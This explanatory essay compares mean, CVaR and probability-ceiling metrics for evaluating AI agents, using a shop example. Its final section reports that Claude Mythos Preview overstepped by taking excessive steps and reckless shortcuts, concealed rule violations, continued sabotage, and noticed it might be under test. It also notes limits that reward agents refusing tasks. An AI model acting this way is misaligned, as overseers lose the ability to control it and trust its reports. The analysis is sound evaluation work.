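In another test, the attacker learned from experience while the defending policies stayed fixed. The more cautious policy, C-MAPPO-GAT, was more stable: its score fell by up to 476 points, compared with up to 1,147 for MAPPO-GAT. Both drops are small next to the 3,000-point gap between the two policies in the main comparison. This test also used only one trained version of each policy.

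The absolute scores are another reason for caution. All 13 policies score in the negative thousands, while Silva cites published scores of −113 for the best hand-written defender in the original competition and −193 for the best learned one. The setups differ, so these figures aren't directly comparable. The numbers of evaluated episodes also match the training lengths, so the averages may include episodes from when the policies were still learning. The experiment is good evidence that a score can fail to reflect a catastrophe, but weaker evidence about which kind of defender a company should use.

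### Training for a better tail

Policies trained on CVaR often don't have the best CVaR in testing. Silva included CVaR-MAPPO, which learns only from the worst tenth of the episodes in each batch, and MAPPO-GNN, which learns from all of them. After training for the same number of episodes, CVaR-MAPPO had a worse CVaR (−6,509 compared with −6,108) and a higher catastrophe rate (9% compared with 1%). The two policies also process the network data differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on CVaR. But CVaR-MAPPO has an obvious disadvantage, because it learns from just one episode when a batch has fewer than 20.

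Tetteh and Fleming found something similar for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with a speed limit. WCSAC, which penalizes an estimate of CVaR, had an average CVaR of 180 over three training runs, while a variant of OQ-SAC that penalized only the mean cost had a CVaR of 0.5. WCSAC estimates CVaR by assuming that future costs follow a normal distribution, which can be badly wrong if costs are usually zero and occasionally large.

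A stricter limit on the mean also controlled the tail in a single training run, where lowering SAC-Lagrangian's mean limit on Hopper from 25 to 5 reduced its CVaR to 0. On the navigation tasks, neither approach produced a policy that was tail-safe and still completed its task. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that control of the tail depends on whether a policy can often be both safe and successful in the same run. Their results fit this, but tail control succeeded only on tasks with walking or running robots and failed only on navigation tasks, so another difference between the tasks could be responsible.

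One method for training language models on human preferences usually has a model play against a copy of itself and try to maximize the average probability that people will prefer its answer. In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) replaced this average with a risk measure that also accounts for the spread or the tail of these probabilities.

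They report better safety results and no statistically significant drop in how often people preferred the model. If that holds more widely, developers can sometimes improve the tail while lowering the mean only slightly, as in Pariente and Indelman's navigation task. But a drop that isn't statistically significant can still be real, and a small loss on every answer may matter to a company that serves millions of users.

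## Choosing the metric from the cost structure

The choice between the mean and CVaR depends mainly on what failures cost and whether anyone can undo them. An evaluator can work through it in this order:

1. List the kinds of failure and estimate what each one costs.
2. For each kind, ask whether someone can reverse it, whether such failures occur independently, and whether their cost fits the same unit as the others.
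3. Fix the test population, meaning which requests count, with what weights, and whether a run is one request or one month.
4. Compare the policies' CVaR curves in a pilot test.
5. Write down the metric, the tail level and any limits, and then run the final test on new cases.

Pan and colleagues also put definitions before metrics. They consider a reliability claim meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. They define failure to include unacceptable behavior as well as wrong results, so an unauthorized deletion counts as a failure even if it does no harm.

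The third step matters because adding easy requests can reverse a CVaR ranking. The fourth can make the fifth much easier. If one policy's curve is never above the other's, and the pilot was large enough to trust, all risk-averse evaluators prefer the same policy. If the curves cross, the costs decide:

| Cost of failures | Metric | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform and independent | Failure rate or mean | Wrong answers about opening hours |
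| Graded, but bearable | Severity-weighted mean | Wrong refunds |
| Unbearable if too much comes at once | CVaR of the total, or the lowest mean within a CVaR limit | Deleted records that use up the month's working time |
| Irreversible and extremely rare | Probability ceiling for each severity class | Records that nobody can restore |

### Fixing the choice before the final test

Anyone who has seen the pilot results knows which tail level favors which policy. The costs should therefore justify the choice of α, and the policy comparison should use only runs that did not influence that choice.

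*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies this separation to companies that want to use AI agents. Its READY framework searches for the cheapest combination of an agent and human review that reaches a required success rate. For example, the company might accept an agent's answer if its stated confidence is above a cutoff and send the rest to a reviewer. The evaluator chooses the cutoff using one set of cases and tests it on another. The combination qualifies only if the lower confidence limit of its success rate reaches the target.

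READY requires a success rate by default and makes a limit on CVaR optional. Chatrath and colleagues recommend adding the CVaR limit only where pass/fail results don't capture the consequences of failure. A company that adds it must fix the loss function, the tail level, the highest tolerable CVaR and the confidence level before looking at the final results. To pass, the policy's upper confidence limit for CVaR must not exceed the highest tolerable value. If the tail contains too few runs for a useful confidence limit, the verdict is "insufficient evidence", and the company may not raise the tolerable value to get a pass.

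This procedure has a weakness when failures are rare. READY's reference method calculates the upper limit with the bootstrap, so policy B would meet any threshold if it happened to delete no records in the test. For rare failures, an upper limit based on the zero-failure rule is safer.

In the READY case study, 16 agent systems worked on 750 clinical audits, such as checking whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but to qualify at a success rate of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review in 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 29.6%. Even when each audit is scored as right or wrong, as in the main analysis, the failure rate of the agent alone is a poor guide to what a company will pay, so the loss has to include the work of human reviewers.

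### Costs the shop can bear

If all failures cost about the same and occur independently, the failure rate is enough, and CVaR would add nothing.

Even when every error does the same harm, it matters whether errors are independent. Staff who can correct a hundred wrong answers spread over a month may not be able to correct a hundred in one afternoon. An evaluator who suspects that errors share a cause should look at the total loss per day or month instead of the loss per request.

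For graded costs, the severity-weighted mean is the right choice as long as the shop can handle the bad periods. Majumdar and Pavone likewise accept expected cost when the cost distribution is known not to have a long tail. The shop can compare an average month with a very bad one to check whether the mean is enough. With 1,000 requests a month and independent failures, policy A's wrong refunds take 16 hours and 40 minutes to correct in an average month. In the worst 0.1% of months, they take about 22 hours on average. A shop that can spare 22 hours has no reason to accept a higher mean cost in exchange for a thinner tail.

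### The break-even band

Even when the curves cross, the choice of metric may not affect the decision. Suppose A fails with probability p and each failure costs 1, while B fails with probability q and each failure costs c. A has the lower mean loss when c is above p/q. If q ≤ α ≤ p, A has the lower CVaR when c is above α/q. For the shop, with p = 10%, q = 0.4% and α = 5%, the break-even values of c are 0.10/0.004 = 25 for the mean and 0.05/0.004 = 12.5 for CVaR, and the metrics disagree only between them. The upper end of this range is p/α times the lower end, a factor of two here, so the range is narrow when A's failure rate is close to the tail level α.

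An evaluator who is unsure of the cost only needs to find out which side of the band it is on. The shop could time employees as they restore a few records. Restoration times will vary, but both metrics depend only on the average, because all of B's deletions fall within the worst 5% of runs.

Uncertainty about B's failure rate can be a larger problem. The following table treats A's rate as known and uses 95% confidence intervals for B's:

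| Evidence about B | Plausible failure rate | Both metrics favor B if a deletion costs less than | Both favor A if it costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 deletions in 1,000 runs | 0.11–1.02% | 4.9 | 92 |
| 40 deletions in 10,000 runs | 0.29–0.54% | 9.2 | 35 |
| Failure rate known exactly | 0.4% | 12.5 | 25 |

After 1,000 runs, the range in which the answer is unclear extends from 49 minutes to more than 15 hours. Most of this range comes from the failure rate and would remain even if everyone agreed on the metric. More runs would help the shop more than debating CVaR.

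If the cost lies inside the band, the evaluator can calculate how much the cautious choice adds to the mean loss. At a cost of 20, choosing A over B adds 0.02 per request, or 3 hours and 20 minutes of work per month. The shop can then decide whether the protection against large losses is worth the extra work.

### Losses that become unbearable together

The premium may be worth paying if the shop has to close once its losses in a month exceed 150. Each run should then cover a month, and α has to match the monthly chance of closing that the shop can accept. B's 5% chance of closing the shop in a month is far too high. At 0.1% a month, the shop has an 89% chance of staying open for ten years.

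The version of B in which an employee confirms each request, which halves the rate of deletions, is a third option. For 1,000 requests a month and independent failures, the monthly losses are as follows:

| Policy | Mean monthly loss | CVaR of the monthly loss at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| B | 80 | 245 |
| B with confirmation | 90 | 216 |
| A | 100 | 133 |

Only A stays within 150. VaR is never higher than CVaR, so a CVaR of at most 150 also guarantees that the loss exceeds 150 in no more than 0.1% of months.

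The shop could choose the policy with the lowest CVaR, or it could set a limit on CVaR and choose the policy with the lowest mean cost among those that meet it. With a limit of 150, both methods select A. With a limit of 220, the first still selects A, but the second selects B with confirmation, which saves 10 a month on average. The second method usually makes more sense when the shop knows how much it can bear, since it has no reason to pay to lower CVaR further once a policy meets the limit.

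If crossing the limit closes the shop no matter how large the excess, capping the probability of crossing it is enough. CVaR is more useful when the size of the excess also matters, for example because the shop has to hire temporary staff for every additional hour.

Nobody can test a policy for thousands of months, so these figures are calculated from failure rates per request, assuming that requests fail independently. If one flaw could plausibly affect many requests at once, the shop should add it to the calculation as a separate scenario with its own probability.

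### Probability ceilings

CVaR is impractical when a failure is irreversible and much rarer than any tail the evaluator can estimate. If CVaR averages over a larger tail, a policy can offset a higher risk of this failure by sufficiently reducing the cost of ordinary ones. A probability ceiling prevents this trade-off by capping how often failures of a given severity may occur. Decision theorists dispute whether a catastrophe should count for more than its expected cost, but an evaluator who can't quantify the loss can't calculate that cost.

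Aviation has the best-known system of ceilings. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives these values in its guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024):

| Severity class | Possible effect on people | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | about 1 in 10 million |
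| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane | about 1 in 1 billion |

The ceilings apply to each failure condition, such as the loss of a particular function. For minor failures, the figure is only a reference, and manufacturers don't have to calculate it. Under a separate rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure seems.

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the origin of the strictest ceiling. The overall goal is less than one accident in 10 million flight hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that can cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion flight hours. The ceiling for each condition therefore depends on the number of conditions. An aircraft with 500 could meet every individual ceiling and still have five times the accident rate the goal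 allows.

Industrial safety engineers use a similar system. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 61508 covers safety functions, such as stopping a machine when someone opens its guard, and sets target failure measures for different safety integrity levels. The equipment manufacturer Schneider Electric explains in *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure* that engineers add up the dangerous failure rates of all the components in a function. The sum must stay below the maximum for the required level.

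To set a ceiling for the shop, suppose that losing a customer's record for good would cost it its licence. The shop accepts at most a 2% chance of this in ten years, during which it will handle 120,000 requests. The ceiling is then

0.02 / 120,000 ≈ 1 in 6 million per request

If there are five ways to lose a record permanently, each could get a fifth of this budget. A policy that exceeds the ceiling is ruled out, no matter how few wrong refunds it issues. The mean or CVaR can then rank the remaining policies.

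### Whether anyone can verify a ceiling

One objection is that nobody can test for such small probabilities. The shop would need 18 million runs without a failure under the zero-failure rule, which is 1,500 years of requests at its current volume. A ceiling that nobody can check might only create an appearance of safety.

Engineers get around this by requiring several failures to coincide and testing each one separately. Suppose the agent can only propose deletions, an employee has to approve them, and the shop keeps backups. It loses a record for good only if all three safeguards fail:

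| What has to go wrong | Test result | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| The agent proposes a wrong deletion | 4 in 1,000 runs | 0.9% |
| The employee approves it | 0 of 300 planted errors approved | 1% |
| The backup can't restore the record | 0 failures in 3,000 attempts | 0.1% |

If these events are independent, the probability of a permanent loss is at most 0.009 × 0.01 × 0.001, or about 1 in 11 million. This is below the ceiling, and establishing it takes 4,300 tests instead of 18 million. Each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, so we can be at least 85% confident that all three hold.

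The multiplication depends heavily on independence. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents based on the same model tended to fail together, which makes multiplying their reliabilities misleading. Suppose the shop replaces the employee with a second agent that runs on the same model and approves half of the first agent's wrong deletions. The limit rises to 4.5 in a million, 27 times the ceiling. Adding failure rates, as under IEC 61508, is safer in this respect because the probability that at least one component fails never exceeds the sum of the separate probabilities, whether or not the failures are independent.

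The FAA generally considers a numerical analysis alone insufficient for catastrophic failures, because the analysis is too uncertain. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, manufacturers may use development assurance, a disciplined process of checking that the requirements are complete and that the design meets them. The process is stricter when the possible failure is more severe. For some emergency evacuation equipment, the FAA could not define scenarios suitable for a probability analysis, so it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead.

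These methods suit conventional software better than language models, whose behavior developers can't derive from a list of requirements. But the shop can apply them to the systems around the agent. Pan and colleagues recommend treating an agent like an untrusted account and restricting its authority with independent controls that it can't override. If the agent has no access to the backups, the shop only has to check that the restriction works and doesn't need to know how often the agent would try to delete them.

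### Ranking limits by priority

A shop with a probability ceiling, a CVaR limit and a mean loss to minimize has to decide how they fit together. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, offers a way to do this for self-driving cars. A rulebook is a list of rules with an order of priority. Each rule has its own measure of violation, its own risk measure, such as the mean or CVaR, and its own threshold. The score for a rule is

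excess = max(risk − threshold, 0)

One option is at least as good as another if, for every rule whose threshold it exceeds by more, it has a smaller excess on some higher-priority rule. All options below a rule's threshold are equally acceptable under that rule, so lower-priority rules can decide between them. Without thresholds, a tiny improvement on the most important rule would outweigh any difference on the others.

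In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car approaches pedestrians on a sidewalk. Slowing down gently makes a collision less severe but more likely, because some pedestrians think that the car is letting them cross. The severity of a collision is the square of the car's speed on impact:

| Maneuver | Probability of a collision | Severity | Mean severity | Other drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 | None |
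| Slow down gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 | Slight delay to traffic |
| Brake hard | 0 | – | 0 | Delay and discomfort |
| Move over by a meter | 0 | – | 0 | Leaves the lane position |

Avoiding collisions comes first, then keeping to the lane. Traffic flow and comfort come last, and neither has priority over the other. If the collision rule allows a 0.1% probability of collision, the car should keep going. If it allows less, the car should brake hard or, if the lane rule allows a deviation of one meter, move over. The car should slow down gently if the collision rule's limit on worst-case severity is at least 175 but below 225.

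The mean ranks keeping speed ahead of slowing down, while CVaR does the reverse if the tail level is below about 0.13%. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no maneuver is best under every choice of risk measure and threshold. A rulebook still requires these choices, but it makes it possible to trace a decision back to them.

The shop's rules could start with the ceiling on permanent losses, then apply a limit of 150 on the monthly CVaR at 0.1%, and then compare mean losses with a threshold of zero. If both policies meet the ceiling, the shop chooses A despite its higher mean loss, because B exceeds the CVaR limit by 95 and A is within it. If better tools halve the cost of a deleted record to 10, B's CVaR falls to about 123. Both policies are then within the limit, so the shop chooses B for its lower mean loss, 0.04 per request compared with 0.10 for A. The last rule needs a threshold of zero because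 otherwise all policies within the limits could tie.

A rulebook can also rank policies that all break an important limit, by choosing the one that exceeds it least. This is useful for a car, which has to do something. But the shop can leave the job to its employees, so it should include that option in the comparison instead of accepting the least bad agent. A policy slightly over a high-priority limit also loses to any policy within it, even one with a far worse mean, so the shop should check whether a small change in the limit would change the winner.

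### Limits that reward doing nothing

An agent can meet the strictest risk limits most easily by avoiding the task. Majumdar and Pavone remark that a self-driving car whose goal is never to crash "would never leave the garage". In Silva's network experiment, an agent that never acted had no catastrophes and caused no disruption.

READY's results show the same problem. When Chatrath and colleagues assumed that human reviewers were right in only 80% of cases, nine of the 16 systems qualified at the 76% target by sending every audit to a reviewer, so the agent decided none of them on its own. Pan and colleagues recommend counting a request for help as a success when an agent recognizes that it lacks support for an answer. This could have a similar effect if the score doesn't penalize asking for help.

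Including the cost of inaction in the loss fixes this. If an employee needs ten minutes for each request that the agent passes on, an agent that passes on everything has a mean loss of 1 per request, ten times that of policy A. READY addresses the problem by choosing the cheapest arrangement that meets the target and reporting the share of cases that people review. An arrangement in which people review every case may qualify, but the company can see from the reported share that it gains nothing from the agent.

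The limits should also apply to the employees who take over from the agent. They delete records by mistake too, so passing every request to them doesn't reduce the probability of a deletion to zero. If the employees meet a limit that no agent meets, the shop should keep the employees, but if they don't meet it either, rejecting the agent won't make the shop meet it.

The choice of metric also affects how often a system avoids its task. In *RCSP*, Han and Zhu (2026) simulated robots that chose their movements by considering possible paths of moving obstacles. They argue that scoring each movement by its worst outcome would make a robot brake, hesitate or take long detours because of one extreme sample, while using the mean would hide rare dangers. They chose CVaR as a compromise, although their main comparison doesn't include a worst-case planner.

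That comparison also suggests that a hard limit need not make a robot timid. Some planners had a safety filter, which checked each movement for sufficient distance from obstacles before the robot carried it out:

| Planner | Reached the goal | Collided | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR with filter | 60 of 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean with filter | 59 of 60 | 1 | 0 |
| CVaR without filter | 11 of 60 | 28 | 21 |

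With the filter, the choice between the mean and CVaR changed the result by one run. Without the filter, the robot collided and ran out of time more often. The filter accounts for progress towards the goal, so it rarely selects standing still. However, the filter made little difference on a public benchmark with different obstacles. The CVaR planner succeeded in 63% of runs and collided in 37% with the filter, compared with 57% and 33% without it.

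## Explaining the comparison to non-specialists

The people who choose between two policies often haven't tested them and may have no statistical training. The shop's board, for instance, needs to know how often each policy fails, what a failure costs, what the bad cases look like and how sure the evaluator is. It also needs to know which value judgment the ranking depends on, because an evaluator who reports only one metric has made that judgment for the board.

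### A page for the board

Suppose the shop gets 1,000 requests a month and has run each policy 1,000 times. The evaluator could convert all costs into working time and show the board the table below. The table uses the word "agents" for the policies because a board would take "policy" to mean a company rule.

| In 1,000 requests | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that go wrong | about 100 | about 4 |
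| Range the test leaves open | 82 to 120 | 1 to 10 |
| Time to repair each mistake | 10 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Total repair time | 16 hours 40 minutes | 13 hours 20 minutes |
| The 50 worst requests | 50 wrong refunds | 4 deleted records, 46 without a mistake |
| Average repair time for those 50 | 10 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Months with over 25 hours of repairs | practically none | about 5 in 100 |

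A short note could go with it:

> Agent B will probably take about three hours and twenty minutes less of the shop's time per month than Agent A. But its mistakes are large, and several in one month could take more than the 25 hours that employees can spare. If the board wants to spend as little time as possible on repairs, it should choose B. If it can't risk such a month, it should choose A and accept the extra repair time. The test found only four of B's mistakes, so the figures for B are rough.

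The mean is presented here as a total, 100 units of cost for one policy and 80 for the other. CVaR at 5% is presented as the average for the 50 worst requests, 1.0 for the first policy and 1.6 for the second. Readers don't need the technical name of either measure. A board member can check the totals by multiplying the number of mistakes by the repair time.

The warning about B belongs in the note because the uncertainty could change the decision. At the lower end of the range, B would need about four hours of repairs a month and would almost never exceed the 25-hour limit. At the upper end, it would average about 34 hours and exceed the limit in four months out of five. The board may reasonably ask for more test runs before it chooses.

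### "CVaR 0.05" on its own

A poor version of the same report would read "CVaR 0.05: A = 1.0, B = 1.6; A preferred." The numbers are correct, but a reader could misunderstand them in several ways:

| Misreading | What the reader would believe about B | Actual figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 is the worst case | No mistake takes more than 16 minutes to repair | A deleted record takes 3 hours 20 minutes |
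| 1.6 is the probability of failure | 1.6% of requests go wrong | 0.4% |
| 0.05 is the probability of failure | 5% of requests go wrong | 0.4% |
| 1.6 is the cost of a typical bad request | A bad request costs about 16 minutes | Every request costs nothing or 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 1.6 is where the worst 5% begin | 5% of requests cost at least 16 minutes | 0.4% do |

Readers who remember a little statistics may also mistake 0.05 for a significance level and conclude that the evaluator has proved a difference between the policies. Majumdar and Pavone call CVaR a deposit, which gives the number a meaning in money, but using that description for a single request would encourage the first misreading.

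No published experiment appears to have tested how well lay readers understand CVaR, under that name or as expected shortfall. The misreadings in the table are therefore plausible guesses, and advice on wording has to rely on experiments with other risk figures.

### Which numbers people take for risk

In *What Drives Risk Perception?*, Holzmeister, Huber and colleagues (2020) showed possible investment returns to 2,213 finance professionals and 4,559 laypeople in nine countries. The investments had the same expected return but differed in the spread and shape of their returns. The probability of losing money best predicted how risky people considered an investment. The variance, which the finance industry commonly uses to measure risk, had no systematic effect on the professionals' ratings, and the results for laypeople were very similar.

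If the board reacts the same way, it will consider A far riskier than B, because A fails 25 times as often. The board could keep that impression even after reading a correct CVaR figure further down the page. The evaluator should therefore put the repair time next to the number of mistakes. However, the survey concerned investments whose returns vary fairly smoothly, and people may react differently to a rare disaster.

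The board's table uses counts out of 1,000 because people find it easier to combine counts than percentages. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) tested this in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*. In one problem, 10 of 1,000 women have breast cancer, and 8 of these 10 test positive, as do 95 of the other 990. Participants had to work out how many of the women who test positive have cancer, which is 8 out of 103. They reasoned correctly in 46% of cases when the problems gave counts like these, called natural frequencies, and in 16% when the same problems gave percentages.

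Later results were less impressive. *Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Natural Frequencies on Bayesian Reasoning* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2017) combined 35 articles and reported an average success rate of about 24% with natural frequencies and 4% with percentages. Natural frequencies help a great deal, but most people still get such problems wrong. The evaluator should therefore calculate B's tail for the board instead of expecting it to do so from a failure rate, a cost and a tail level.

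The counts should also share a denominator. "1 in 10" and "1 in 250" are correct failure rates for A and B, but a hurried reader may notice the larger number and think B is worse. Pighin and colleagues (2011) found that people judged a medical risk to be higher when it was written as "1 in X" than when the same risk was written with a larger numerator. Sirota and colleagues (2014) confirmed the effect but found it to be smaller.

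### How long a period to show

A small probability per request or per trip can look negligible even when the risk over several years is substantial. In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978) told some people the risk of injury or death on a single car trip and others the risk over a lifetime of driving. Of those given the lifetime figures, 39% expected to wear a seat belt more often as a result, compared with 10% of those given the single-trip figures. The study recorded these intentions but did not check whether people then wore seat belts more often.

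*Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) reports six newer experiments that measured decisions with money at stake. Showing people the cumulative probability of a rare loss over a longer period made them more willing to protect themselves against it, and this effect persisted when they decided repeatedly and saw the outcomes.

With B, the shop has a 5% chance of an unbearable month. If mistakes occur independently, the chance of at least one such month is a little under one half over a year and about 96% over five years. An evaluator could therefore push the board towards either policy by choosing the period. The most defensible period is the one the decision covers, such as the length of the supplier's contract. The evaluator can also report the monthly figure, and should use the same periods for A and B.

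### Admitting uncertainty

Evaluators sometimes leave out ranges because they fear a board will lose confidence in the whole report. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this concern in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers*. They ran five experiments with a total of 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, using facts about topics such as immigration and global warming. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the researchers expressed the uncertainty in words rather than as a numerical range.

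The evaluator can therefore write "about 4, and plausibly between 1 and 10" with little risk of losing the board's trust. "About 4, although there is some uncertainty" is worse because the board can't tell from it whether the true number might be 5 or 50. The experiments measured trust in published facts, so they don't show whether a board would make a better decision with the range.

### Dots and colored boxes

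A picture can show uncertainty without technical terms. In a quantile dot plot, each dot stands for an equally likely outcome, so people can count dots instead of estimating areas. Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) tested such plots in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*. Participants decided when to leave for a bus and earned more for better decisions. Those who saw 50 dots showing when the bus might arrive achieved 97% of the best possible expected payoff, five percentage points more than those who saw only a single predicted time. Written statements of probability were less helpful, and their effect depended on which probability they gave.

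This design would fail for the shop. With 50 dots, each dot represents 2% of requests, so A's mistakes would fill five dots, while B's would fill a fifth of one dot, which is too little to show, and B would look flawless. A grid of 1,000 small squares avoids this, with 100 colored squares for A and four for B. The evaluator can then enlarge the 50 worst requests under each policy and draw each as a bar whose height is the repair time. The board would see 50 short bars for A, and four bars twenty times as tall next to 46 empty places for B.

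Many companies instead use a risk matrix, which sorts risks into colored boxes by likelihood and severity. Cox (2008) analyzed these matrices mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks. They perform worst when frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe, as with the shop's two policies, and can then lead to decisions that are worse than random.

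Suppose a matrix has one threshold at a failure rate of 1% and another at a cost of 10 per failure. A policy is red if it exceeds both thresholds, yellow if it exceeds only one, and green otherwise.

| Policy | Failure rate | Cost of each failure | Color | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1 | yellow | 0.10 |
| B | 0.4% | 20 | yellow | 0.08 |
| C | 1.1% | 11 | red | 0.12 |
| D | 0.9% | 1,000 | yellow | 9.00 |

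The matrix doesn't distinguish A from B, and it ranks C as worse than D even though D's mean loss is about 74 times as high. CVaR at 5% would also rank D as far worse than C.

The colors may also distort decisions. Proto, Recchia and colleagues (2023) found preliminary evidence in two randomized studies that people place extra value on reducing a risk if the reduction moves it into a box of a different color. In the example, cutting C's failure rate from 1.1% to 0.9% would turn it yellow and save 0.02 per request, while cutting A's from 10% to 2% would save 0.08 without changing its color.

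### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had a similar result to explain in April 2026, when it gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a language model with strong cybersecurity skills. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic describes the model as the best-aligned it had released by essentially every measure it had, where alignment means how well a model's behavior matches what its developers intend. But Anthropic also thought the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released.

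Anthropic compares a more capable model to an experienced mountain guide. The guide is more careful than a novice, but clients hire the guide for harder climbs in more dangerous places, and the added danger can outweigh the added care. Similarly, a more capable model can do more harm when it misbehaves, its methods are harder for users to follow, and people give it more freedom with less supervision.

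Some invented numbers make the comparison concrete:

| Guide and route | Accidents in 1,000 trips | Harm per accident | Mean harm per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, easy hills | 10 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Experienced guide, easy hills | 1 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Experienced guide, high peaks | 2 | 50 | 0.1 |

The experienced guide is ten times safer than the novice on the same hills, but the novice's clients are ten times safer on the trips that each guide actually leads. "Best-aligned" refers to the first comparison and "greatest risk" to the second, so the two statements don't contradict each other.

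The mean alone can produce the reversal, as it does for the guides. If a new model fails half as often as the old one but its average failure does more than twice as much harm, its mean harm per task is higher. Readers can easily mistake this for a conflict between the mean and CVaR, because Anthropic calls the model exceptionally well aligned in its "average-case behavior" while warning about rare failures with more dramatic consequences. Anthropic published neither a mean harm nor a CVaR, so nobody can calculate whether the two would rank the models differently.

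The evidence about the bad cases also needs careful wording. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, generally cases where the model took excessive steps to finish a difficult task. Nearly all, including the most severe, involved earlier versions. The company had seen no comparably severe misbehavior from the final version, although it still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake. The claim that the released model carried the greatest risk therefore rests largely on reasoning about its abilities and uses, not on the number of incidents. But the company's automated tests had not made clear how severe the incidents could be, which is a good reason not to rely on the average test result.

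Non-specialists would also struggle with the published rates. For attempts by earlier versions to conceal rule violations, the system card gives a rate below 0.001% of interactions (10 per million) and, for clear cases found by automated monitoring, below one per million coding transcripts. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the same day, gives a rate below 0.0002% of completions (2 per million) for dishonesty about such actions or attempts to make them harder to notice. Because the units differ, readers can't tell whether the figures agree. They also can't convert them into expected incidents per month without knowing how much people use the model.

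Relative figures can also mislead readers about how often a behavior occurs. Anthropic reports that when external testers started the model partway through an act of sabotage, it was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue. A reader could easily conclude that the model commits sabotage twice as often in normal use. In the detailed results, the rates were 7% for a later version of Mythos Preview and 3% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, and they apply only when the sabotage is already underway. The evaluator should state this condition and both rates in the same sentence.

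### How outsiders read the guide analogy

Anthropic wrote that greater capability can "more than cancel out" greater caution, so that the risk rises. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* instead said that increases in caution and capability "tend to cancel each other out", which would leave the risk about the same. A table showing the two risks side by side would have been harder to misquote.

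Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, argue that the guide analogy is faulty because it treats software as a person and makes danger look like a choice, as if everyone affected had hired the guide. They instead compare people to passengers on a plane, with AI as the engine and partly the plane itself.

This comparison shows more clearly who bears the risk, but it doesn't explain how a more careful system can be more dangerous, which was the point of the guide. The objection about choice also applies to the shop. The board's table includes only employees' time, but the customers whose records disappear never agreed to take that risk to save the shop three hours a month. If the customers' losses matter to the board, the evaluator has to add them to the loss assigned to a deleted record or list them separately.

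Others objected to the word "aligned". In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi accepts that the most aligned model so far can also be the one whose failures are most dangerous, but warns that a model can look aligned without being so. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who would have accepted a claim of "new high scores on our alignment benchmarks" but argues that a capable model can predict what examiners want to see. Anthropic's findings give this some support. In about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioral tests, the model privately considered that it might be in a test.

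An evaluator can avoid this dispute by stating what the test measured, such as "B made four mistakes in 1,000 test requests." Calling B "the safer agent" requires further assumptions about real use and about how much harm a mistake does.

### One-word risk ratings

In the risk update, Anthropic rated the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The comparison with previous models is useful because it shows readers the direction of change, but the rating doesn't include a number.

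People interpret such phrases very differently. *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) tested the vocabulary of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 24 countries. The panel uses "very unlikely" for probabilities below 10%, but readers typically took its phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than it intended. Printing the numerical range next to the phrase narrowed this gap. Anthropic may have had no defensible number to print for a risk this poorly understood, but the shop has numbers, so its evaluator has no reason to replace "5 months in 100" with "low".

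A label can also change for reasons that readers can't see. In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Anthropic later attributed this change to a higher rating to its increased uncertainty after it had disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests. Its best estimate of the risk hadn't clearly risen. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the company as saying that its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating. The one-word rating combined the size of the risk with the company's doubt about it, whereas the board's table lists them separately, with "about 4" in one row and "1 to 10" in the next.
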